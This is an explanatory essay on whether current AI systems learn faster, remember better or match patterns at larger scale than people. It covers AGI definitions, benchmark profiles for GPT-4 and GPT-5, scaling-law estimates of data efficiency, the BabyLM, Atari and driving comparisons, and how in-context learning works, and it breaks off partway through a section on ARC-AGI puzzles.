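# Learning speed, perfect memory and large-scale pattern matching: which of the abilities ascribed to AGI current AI systems have

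## What AGI is said to be able to do, and how the claims can be measured

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI with the breadth of human cognitive ability, unlike a program that can only play chess or read X-rays. Popular accounts tend to claim that an AGI will also learn faster than any person, forget nothing, and find patterns in more data than a person could study in a lifetime.

The term AGI dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that would "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that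 time, and perhaps to that model, Live Science reported in *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The claims about these three abilities draw on two bodies of thought that popular accounts don't distinguish. One consists of attempts to define AGI by comparison with human ability. The other is an argument that minds running on computers would surpass human ability, because hardware is faster than a brain, can be larger, and can hold copies of a mind. A system could match a well-educated adult in everything and still have none of the three abilities, or have one of them and fall far short of an adult elsewhere.

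### Definitions that set the mark at the human level

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. This definition is based on results and does not specify how the system learns or remembers. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd compares it with three other prominent definitions and finds that all four measure AI against people, but against different groups: skilled workers, well-educated adults, or humans in general. Todd, writing when GPT-5.4 was current, concluded that no system yet met any of the four.

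François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, meaning how much skill a system gains on unfamiliar tasks relative to its prior knowledge and experience. If a program needs millions of games to reach master strength at a board game, all that practice counts against it. Semafor reported in *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* that Chollet criticizes most AI tests for rewarding knowledge more than reasoning, which favors systems trained on vast amounts of text. Of all the definitions, his is the closest to the claim that AGI "learns faster", although it measures how much experience a system needs rather than how much time it takes.

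*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. Each group points to a broad ability. The paper adapts these abilities into ten domains, including knowledge, reasoning, two kinds of long-term memory, and speed. Each domain contributes up to 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

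Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but different ones: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. They would give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report what share of the people the system beats in each faculty, without a total score. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each. So far this is only a plan, and the paper's example profiles are of imaginary systems. Learning is also one of the five faculties for which Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, find the largest shortage of good tests.

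The two lists divide learning and memory differently. Hendrycks and colleagues put the ability to keep learning new things under "long-term memory storage". Burnell and colleagues treat learning as acquiring knowledge and memory as retaining it, so a system that never takes in a correction fails at learning, while one that takes it in and later loses it fails at memory. They leave speed off their list of faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they want evaluators to record it for every task.

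Nobody in this group asks for a perfect memory. Hendrycks and colleagues base their test items on a human standard. In one, the system sees a set of 10 to 20 words and, after 48 hours' worth of other experience, must name at least 90% of them, with no more than 10% of its answers being words that were never in the set. When the system recalls a 3,000-word story after the same delay, the grader checks plot, motives and themes and ignores the exact sentences. Only short items, such as a phone number, a limerick or a three-step proof, must be recalled word for word. This standard may be harder for an adult to meet than it sounds, but it still allows plenty of forgetting. Burnell and colleagues list forgetting among the abilities an AGI should have, because a memory works better when it sheds what is outdated, wrong or irrelevant.

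Pattern matching is also measured against human performance. Hendrycks and colleagues test induction, the discovery of a rule from a few examples, with puzzles like those in IQ tests. A system gets no marks if it does worse than the average person, half marks if it falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and full marks if it does better than that. The score does not depend on the size of the dataset, and their definition explicitly excludes the combined knowledge of all educated people, which would be superhuman.

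### The argument that digital minds would exceed human ones

The superhuman half of the popular list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which lists ten advantages that a digital mind could have over a biological one. Five concern hardware: faster computing elements, faster internal communication, more elements, more storage, and greater reliability. The other five concern software: a program is easy to edit, copy, and extend with new modules, and its copies can easily coordinate with each other and exchange files of memories. AI Impacts reproduces the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

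Bostrom argues that both the amount a machine can store and the speed at which it retrieves it could be "vastly greater" than in humans. A person can hold about four or five chunks of information in mind at once. On one estimate, an adult brain stores about a billion bits in the long term, around a hundredth of what a cheap smartphone held when his book appeared. Microprocessors also don't tire within hours or decay over decades as brains do.

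This is the closest thing to a scholarly basis for the idea that AGI will never forget, but Bostrom writes about capacity, access and reliability, and never says that a digital mind will recall everything it has met. His support for the third claim, pattern matching at superhuman scale, is even more indirect. He says that brains have native support for parallel pattern matching, and that machines have the advantage in long chains of fast sequential steps, which brains handle badly. He also suggests that a larger working memory might let a mind grasp at a glance relationships that people can only work out through laborious calculation, and that millions of added sensors could give it more data.

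The argument concerns what the hardware allows, but whether a given program makes use of it depends on how the program stores what it learns. A phone returns a saved photograph bit for bit, while a language model running on similar chips does not keep its training text in that way.

### How a present-day system is put together

The AGI debate centres on large language models. A language model is a neural network, essentially a very long calculation that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. These weights store nearly everything the model has learned.

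The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. In *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, it receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

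$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

A model that gave the right token a probability of one half gets a penalty of 0.69. If the probability was one in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6. The program changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this step over trillions of tokens. Later stages train the model on worked examples and reward it for good answers, again by changing the weights.

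A sentence from the training text survives in the model, if at all, as tiny changes spread across weights that also carry the effects of everything else the model was trained on. Frequent statements leave a stronger trace than rare ones, and the model has no index for looking up whether it contains a given fact.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after the developer releases it. The model can then use new information only through its *context window*, the text and other input available to it at one moment, which can hold a limited number of tokens. If a user pastes in the rules of an unfamiliar game, the model may get better at the game within the conversation. This is called *in-context learning*. The improvement depends on the contents of the window and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is lost when the window is cleared.

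A *harness* is the software around the model that passes it inputs, carries out its actions and controls what it keeps between steps. *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*, published by Entrepreneur, lists the parts of a harness as prompt assembly, tool access, memory management and error recovery. A harness can save notes to a file and put them back into the context window a week later, so the whole system remembers something the model alone would have lost.

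The harness can make a large difference to test results. Business Standard reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles without instructions, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning from one move to the next and 62.7% with a standard harness that discarded it. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including the harness, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and people will use them together. They concede that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator, and they suggest giving the human participants the same tools.

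### The 2025 scores, and what an average hides

Hendrycks and colleagues applied their test to two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
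| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The two zeros for storing new memories follow almost directly from how the models work. The rules require a new session, separate from the one in which the system first met the material, with external tools switched off. Under those conditions, a model with fixed weights can't carry anything over from the first session. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), one of whom also co-wrote the paper, describe such models as "frozen" after training and think that only a breakthrough, perhaps lasting changes to the weights, will fill the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues call the usual substitute, a very long context window, a "capability contortion", meaning that a strength in one domain covers for a weakness in another. In their view,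 it takes a lot of computation and fails when a job needs weeks of accumulated experience.

The rest of the table can show that a system falls short of a person, but not how far it surpasses one, because full marks mean human proficiency and a system gets no extra points for exceeding it. The table therefore doesn't measure the popular claims. Khoja and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as much faster than people at reading, writing and arithmetic, yet it scores 3 out of 10 for speed, because several of the other items require quick reactions to images or sounds, or drawing with a mouse. The models also hold more knowledge than any person, but the score for knowledge is 9.

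The total has a problem of its own, which Hendrycks and colleagues point out themselves. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would score 90% and still suffer from a form of amnesia that severely limited its use. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the objection into a formula. An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages,

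$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, from 0 to 1, and $p$ sets how far strengths may compensate for weaknesses. At $p=1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, in which the scores are multiplied together so that one very low score drags down the rest, and at $p=-1$ the weakest domains dominate. The final score is the mean of $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from $-1$ to $1$.

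On this measure GPT-5 scores 24% and GPT-4 scores 7%. (Fourati starts from a total of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the current figure.) The calculation replaces each zero with one millionth, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. The choice of replacement value greatly affects the geometric mean, which is 16% for GPT-5, but changes the overall score by only a point or two. The hypothetical system with nine perfect domains and no memory storage, which averages 90%, scores a little under 40%.

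Whether that is too harsh depends on how much the other nine abilities rely on the missing one, which no formula can determine. Fourati supports the lower figure by noting that it is close to GPT-5's results on a hard puzzle benchmark. This is weak support, since percentages on unrelated scales can agree by chance. Whichever figure is used, the memory score is more informative than the total for any claim about memory.

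Newer models have overtaken all the models these figures describe. The project site of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A separate index of general capability from Epoch AI, which combines other tests, rose from 126 for GPT-4 to 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A newer model would therefore almost certainly get a higher total, but the index is little guide to its memory score. Todd guessed that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would do better than GPT-5, above all on memory, but doubted that it would reach full marks everywhere. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model will reach 95% by the end of 2028, and has since grown more confident in that forecast, according to a note on the reposted article by Khoja and Hiscott.

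Another doubt is whether human tests should be used for machines at all. Psychologists have shown that scores on their test items correlate in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a critique from June 2026, treats it as an open question whether the same items measure the same property in a machine, and whether people and machines are tested under comparable conditions of memory, tools and prompting. Recalling 18 out of 20 words after two days is evidence of a working long-term memory in a person, but a system could get the same score by reading the words from a file it had saved.

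### Splitting the claims into quantities

Broad labels are a poor guide to what a system can do. "Sample efficiency" means how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* describes it as probably a crude label for several intertwined capabilities, such as learning to drive in a few dozen hours, finding the rule of a puzzle from two examples, and settling into a new job. A system might be able to solve the puzzle but not settle into the job. "Memory" and "pattern recognition" also cover several abilities each, and a system might have only some of them.

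The table below divides each popular claim into things that someone can count. Readers can use each count to compare a system with a person and with the superhuman ability described in the claim. A system may match a person but still fall short of the claim.

| Popular claim | What to measure | Counted in |
|---|---|---|
| Learns faster | Data needed in training | Words or tokens needed to reach a given skill, against what a person hears and reads |
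| | Learning a new task while doing it | Examples, attempts or moves before success |
| | Learning from experience after release | Improvement over a series of tasks, and loss of earlier skills |
| | Thinking speed and copying | Output per second, and the time and cost of giving one system's skill to another |
| Never forgets | Word-for-word memory of training text | Share of passages the model can reproduce exactly |
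| | Recall of facts | Shares of questions answered correctly, answered falsely and declined |
| | Memory outside the weights | Accuracy as the input grows longer, or as time passes between sessions |
| Sees patterns in everything | Finding patterns in very large datasets | Accuracy against specialists, and discoveries that later tests confirm |
| | Extending patterns to new problems | Drop in accuracy on cases unlike the training data |

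## How much data training needs, compared with a human

A language model learns from its training text in very small steps. Suppose the text contains the sentence "The capital of Peru is Lima", and after the first five words the model gives "Lima" a probability of 0.2, which means a penalty, or loss, of 1.61. The training program then works backwards through the network and calculates, for each weight $w$, how steeply the penalty would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. In the simplest version, it moves the weight a short way down that slope:

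$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial w}$$

The number $\eta$, called the learning rate, is tiny. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes one set of runs in which it never exceeded 0.00015 and each step covered about half a million tokens. A higher rate would correct the prediction for the line about Peru sooner but spoil the predictions for many other sentences, which share the same weights. Seeing the line once therefore raises the probability of "Lima" very little.

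### Two data budgets

People seem to learn from far less data than AI models do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million words by adulthood. He estimates that frontier models, the most capable at a given time, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference close to a million-fold.

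For the ratio to be a million, a model would have to train on 200 trillion tokens. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, lists training corpora for leading open models, from about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 to 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Those are 75,000 to 200,000 times Patel's human figure, so 100,000 is a safer round number than a million. The difference between tokens and words hardly matters at this scale.

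Even that number compares only total amounts of data, and the model and the human don't end up learning the same things. The model's text covers law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages, far more than any one person studies. The totals also don't show how little data would be enough. Text from the internet has been cheap, so developers have mostly added more of it instead of getting models to learn more from each page.

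Patel's comparison of single skills avoids some of this. Someone who has finished school can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors. To teach a pretrained model a new kind of office work, an AI company may pay hundreds of experts to write examples and grading rules. It then has the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice.

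### Evolution and the senses

A newborn inherits the results of evolution, which one could count as pretraining, but Patel argues that the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network. It has about 3 billion base pairs, or roughly 750 megabytes at two bits each (Patel counts a byte per pair and gets 3 gigabytes), and only 1–2% of it codes for proteins. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes.

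Evolution could still have given humans a good way of learning. Patel himself thinks it found something like the settings of the training program and the goals it trains towards, which take up little room and might let people learn much more from each hour of experience. The LessWrong essay gives curiosity as an example. Agent57, a game-playing program that earned extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, beat the standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari test, including some where earlier programs had made almost no progress. Evolution may well explain part of the gap, but a machine without those inherited advantages still needs the data.

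Sensory input is harder to account for, because there is no agreed way to count it. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for everything a person takes in before adulthood, which is still far below a frontier corpus. The LessWrong essay uses measurements of nerve cells in the retina, which suggest that the two eyes together send the brain about 12 million bits of distinct information per second, or some 300 terabytes over the waking hours of the first 12 years. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens takes up about 80 terabytes. By this count, the child has received about 4 times as much data as the model in raw storage, or about 15 times as much after adjusting for how predictable text is.

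Patel's figure works out to between 25 and a few hundred tokens per waking second, so the two estimates differ on how much data a second of vision counts as. Much of what the eye sends is repetition, since a wall looks the same from one second to the next, and the essay's calculation counts most of that repetition.

Evidence from people born blind avoids the counting problem. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who replied to the essay, estimates that over 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and points out that blind people are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need sight. Patel makes the same argument, and adds that deaf people who communicate by signing and reading take in much less language than his figure of 200 million words. Neither group is much slower to learn, as they would be if the amount of sensory data were what made humans quick learners.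 Some small part of experience may still matter a great deal, such as handling objects and noticing what happens.

### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger networks learn more from the same text. Patel estimates that the brain has 100 trillion synapses and a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion parameters (another word for weights). If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a parameter, which is far from certain, perhaps models will learn as efficiently as humans once they are 20 times bigger.

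Hoffmann and colleagues provide a way to check. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the final loss, which is the average penalty per token:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. The fitted values were $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

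Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to $N \times D$. For a fixed amount of it, a developer can have a larger model or more data. At the best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, a small percentage increase in $N$ gains exactly as much as the matching decrease in $D$ loses:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Replacing the size term in the formula with $(\beta/\alpha)$ times the data term gives the total loss above the floor:

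$$L - E = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Now let the network grow without limit. The size term vanishes, and the data term alone may be as large as the whole sum was before. So the model can make do with a smaller dataset $D'$ for which

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

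With the constants above, this is $1.82^{3.57}$, or about 8.5, so an infinitely large network would need about an eighth of the data. Growing the network from 5 trillion to 100 trillion parameters would cut the requirement by a factor of only about 4.5. Patel rounds the limit to 10 and concludes that humans must be on a different curve.

The formula's original constants were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 data points off a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early (Chinchilla is the model that Hoffmann's team built to test their result). The formula also treats size and data as independent. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on two large sets of training runs, an earlier collection called Farseer and their own SK-Grid, and found that increasing both together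 helps more than the sum predicts. Their version raises the sum of the last two terms to a power $k$. This changes the fitted exponents but not the derivation above, because whatever minimises the sum also minimises its power.

| Fit | α | β | Most data that a larger model could save |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.35 | 0.37 | 7.1 times |
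| Videau and colleagues, original formula, Farseer | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| Videau and colleagues, coupled formula, Farseer | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, original formula, SK-Grid | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, coupled formula, SK-Grid | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

The choice of starting model affects the result more than the choice of fit. The derivation assumes a compute-optimal model, with about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites ratios of 2,000 to 1. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the formula allows the data to be cut by a factor of about 58 with Hoffmann's constants and 175 with the corrected ones, though part of that saving comes from reversing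 the decision to keep the model small. If a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters, as Patel guesses, and trained on 100 trillion tokens, its ratio is about 20 to 1, so the lower figures for a compute-optimal model probably apply to it.

None of these figures comes near 100,000, but they all describe one family of networks, trained in roughly one pass over fresh text, and they extrapolate far beyond the models anyone measured. The formula doesn't rule out a different learning method with much better constants, and the brain may use one.

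### Training on a child's ration of text

The BabyLM Challenge tests how well language models learn from an amount of text closer to what a person encounters. Its *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) invited teams to train models on either 10 million or 100 million words, and the larger amount is about what a 13-year-old has encountered. The challenge scores every model on the same tests of grammar and language understanding. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), which extends the idea to 45 languages, about 39% of the original training text resembled what children hear and read, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia.

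Entrants have tested most of the obvious explanations for why children do so well. Putting easy text before hard text brought little improvement. Training on speech addressed to children doesn't consistently help models learn grammar in English, French or German. In 2025 the contest had separate tracks for models that learn by interacting and for models that also receive images. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) reports that no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones and no entry with images beat the organisers' baselines, so the organisers merged both tracks into the main contest. These results give little support to the idea that sight or interaction explains children's advantage, though they come from particular small models, and someone may yet find the right way to use images or conversation.

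Commercial developers care about data efficiency because the computing power used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by only about 3%, according to Kim and colleagues. The simplest response is to train on the same text again. Earlier work summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) found that up to four passes are almost as good as fresh text, but the benefit then fades quickly. Paraphrasing the text with another model also has diminishing returns. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, tested both methods on models of up to 600 million parameters and found that computing power becomes a poorer substitute for data as the model and the dataset grow.

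Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could be with unlimited computing power but only 200 million tokens of training text, which is close to Patel's figure for a human upbringing. With the usual training method, more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the model worse, because it began fitting chance patterns in that text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

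Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step, which reduces memorisation, and the best setting for the larger models was over 30 times the usual one. With this recipe the size exponent was 1.02 instead of Hoffmann's 0.34, which shows that the constants depend on how one trains. Even so, the loss levelled off as the models grew.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models (an ensemble) lowered the loss further. The combined method, extrapolated to unlimited computing power, needed 5.17 times less data than the standard recipe. On mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat ordinary training on 73 billion, which the team counts as a 17.5-fold reduction in data.

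In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) went further with half as much text. They followed the rules of Slowrun, a challenge that allows 100 million tokens and almost any amount of computing power. During training they saved many versions of a 1.8-billion-parameter model, trained each new version partly to imitate the one before, and combined them all with learned weightings. After 256 passes in total, the combined model performed as well as a standard recipe would with 12 times as much data. After 960 passes the figure was 12.9, a small improvement for nearly four times the computing.

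The q0 system answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles. It was trained on about as many tokens as the number of words a 13-year-old has encountered.

The 12.9-fold saving overlaps with the 8.5-fold saving from an infinitely large network, because the data-limited recipes already use models that are very large for their data. Even if the two could be multiplied in full, the combined saving would be about 110-fold, which would reduce the original 100,000-fold gap to roughly 1,000-fold. The LessWrong essay describes further tricks, including a warm-up on 160 million tokens of computer-generated grid patterns, which sped up later learning from real text by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. Current methods could clearly use data more efficiently, but nobody has shown that a model can reach an educated adult's command of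 language from as few words as an adult has heard and read.

### Two hours of Atari

Outside language, AI can learn from almost as little data as a person needs. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it for good results. The Atari 100k benchmark gives such a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 old video games. According to *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), that amounts to 1.85 hours of play, about the time a person needs to become reasonably good. A score of 0 means random play and 1 means the human score.

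*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) reports a score of 0.96, averaged over the middle half of the results so that a few extreme scores don't skew it. The work built on an earlier program, BBF, which scored 0.84 under the same conditions. Making BBF's network about five times larger lowered the score to 0.72. Using a similar number of parameters for five networks that pool their estimates produced the 0.96, with about eight times as much computation as BBF. Kim's team also found that several modest networks beat one big one when working with text.

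Another program, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. Its median score is 1.29, according to the LessWrong essay, and it beats the human score in 15 of the 26 games. It fails badly in others, such as Private Eye, a detective game with rare rewards, where it scored 100 points and the human player scored about 70,000.

These programs start with no built-in concept of a wall or an enemy, so matching a person after two hours is impressive. Byrnes objects that the two hours leave out most of the practice, because the programs repeatedly replay their experience or play imaginary games inside their own model of the world. A person who replays a game in their head has to stop paying attention to something else. Counting only real hours is right for an engineer whose data is expensive, but it makes the programs look too good in a comparison with human learning.

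Much of people's learning speed may come from what they already know. In a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, described in the LessWrong essay, players finished a simple platform game in under 2 minutes. When the researchers disguised its ladders, monsters and other objects, the same task took more than 20 minutes. Most of the disguises hardly affected a learning program that the researchers tested on a smaller version of the game, since it had never relied on prior knowledge of such objects.

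Other games show wider gaps. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a program driven by curiosity may need 37 hours of play to finish a game that a typical person works out in under 10. AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, learned from about 18 years of recorded human games and then about 13,300 years of games against itself. A talented person can become competitive in under a year. According to the same article, the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues proposed testing whether an AI can play any of the 100 most popular games on a major app store, without having trained on it, in the time a person would need.

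### Learning to drive

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. When the LessWrong essay appeared, Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers had driven 10 billion miles with its supervised system. Patel says the companies have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life count as training.

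That holds for Tesla, because driving 10 billion miles at 25 miles an hour takes 400 million hours, about 4,000 times the waking hours in 16 years. For Waymo the ratio is under 100, although it also trains on billions of simulated miles. Both totals count the miles driven, which may be more than the systems needed to learn.

The LessWrong essay attributes much of the difference to the car's computer. Tesla's current computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters, while the human brain has thousands of times as many synapses. In Hoffmann's formula, if $N$ is small and fixed, the developer can only increase $D$, and no amount of data removes the loss due to the network's size.

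Byrnes doesn't think hardware is the main obstacle. He accepts that comparing 30 hours of lessons with millions of miles is unfair, but says nobody has a general learning program that could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he argues, a company would have used it, because that would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The essay's author replied that such a program might be too big to run in a car, and gave about a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from around two years of varied driving. No one has tried EfficientZero V2 at that scale.

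### Whether the gap matters if training happens once

A company pays for training once and can then run as many copies of the model as it has computers for. If training cost a billion dollars and the model served ten billion sessions, it would add ten cents to the cost of each session. Patel imagines a person who had to read every public code repository before they could write a program. Nobody would hire them, because they could still work on only one project at a time, but a model that needs as much reading can work for millions of customers. The LessWrong essay similarly argues that models could stay 100 times less efficient than people indefinitely and still automate jobs quickly.

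This works where a developer can get the data. In a second essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that many skills can't be practised in bulk. In programming, a thousand copies of a model can attempt the same task in identical sandboxes, and a test can check each answer. Ordering something from an online shop is just as easy to check, yet models have been slower to learn such tasks. Patel thinks this is partly because a real shop would block a thousand bots trying the same purchase, so developers have to build imitation websites first.

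Training data is even harder to collect for building a company, winning a court case or running an election campaign. The result may take months or years, and no one can rerun a campaign a thousand times with small changes to find out what worked. Anyone learning these tasks has to learn efficiently from a handful of attempts, because more aren't available.

Optimists reply that a model can pick up general skills from millions of tasks that do allow practice, then learn the rest of a job from what it sees while working. If so, slow learning in training would matter much less. Patel calls this an open empirical question and asks whether spending a trillion dollars on practice environments, instead of billions, would be enough to settle it.

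## Learning a new task while doing it

Some jobs can't be practised many times, so a newcomer may get only a few examples or attempts. The optimists' argument about these jobs therefore depends on in-context learning.

### How examples change what a model does

Suppose a user gives a language model three pairs of number lists and asks it to complete a fourth:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 4 2 | 2 4 |
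| 1 3 5 | 5 3 1 |
| 6 8 7 9 | 9 7 8 6 |
| 3 9 4 1 | ? |

The first pair fits at least three rules, which are sorting the numbers in rising order, swapping the first and last, and reversing the whole list. The second pair rules out sorting, which would have left 1 3 5 unchanged. Swapping the ends of the third list would give 9 8 7 6, which doesn't match its output. Of the three rules, only reversal fits every pair, so the missing output is 1 4 9 3.

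A model can find this answer without further training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of network that dates from 2017 and has attention as its central operation. The model represents each token in the window as a long list of numbers. It multiplies that list by some of its fixed weights to get three shorter lists: a query (roughly, what information this position needs), a key (what kind of information it holds) and a value (the information itself). To predict the next token, the model compares the query $q$ at the last position with the key $k_j$ at every position $j$, and turns the results into shares that add up to 1:

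$$a_j = \frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_m e^{\,q\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query. The model then adds up the values, each multiplied by its share $a_j$, so the positions that match the query best have the most influence on the prediction.

A large model does this many times in each of dozens of layers. In the example, early layers can mark each number with its place in its list. Later layers can compare the finished lines and detect that every output begins with the last number of its input. At the end of the unfinished line, the model then gives most of its attention to the 1 in "3 9 4 1", and "1" becomes the most probable next token. The model adds it to the window and repeats the calculation for the second number. Real models may divide the work less neatly, but the principle is the same.

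The weights do not change. Only the shares $a_j$ are new, because the model recalculates them from whatever is in the window. If the user swapped the three examples for ones that double each number, the same weights would give 6 18 8 2.

Pretraining, the slow learning described in the previous section, produces this second, much faster kind. Ordinary text is full of tables, lists and repeated phrases in which earlier entries help to predict later ones, and a network that uses the earlier entries gets a lower penalty.

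Feedback works the same way as examples. When a model makes a move in a game, the harness adds the result to the context window, and the model can use both to choose its next move. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can also write down a possible rule in the window and check it against each example.

### Grid puzzles with a new rule every time

François Chollet published the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure this kind of learning. Each puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be that objects fall as if under gravity, or that everything disappears except the largest shape. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a technical report from the ARC Prize Foundation.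 Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried out combinations of hand-written operations. Making language models bigger helped little. In March 2026, the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 if they answered without reasoning first.

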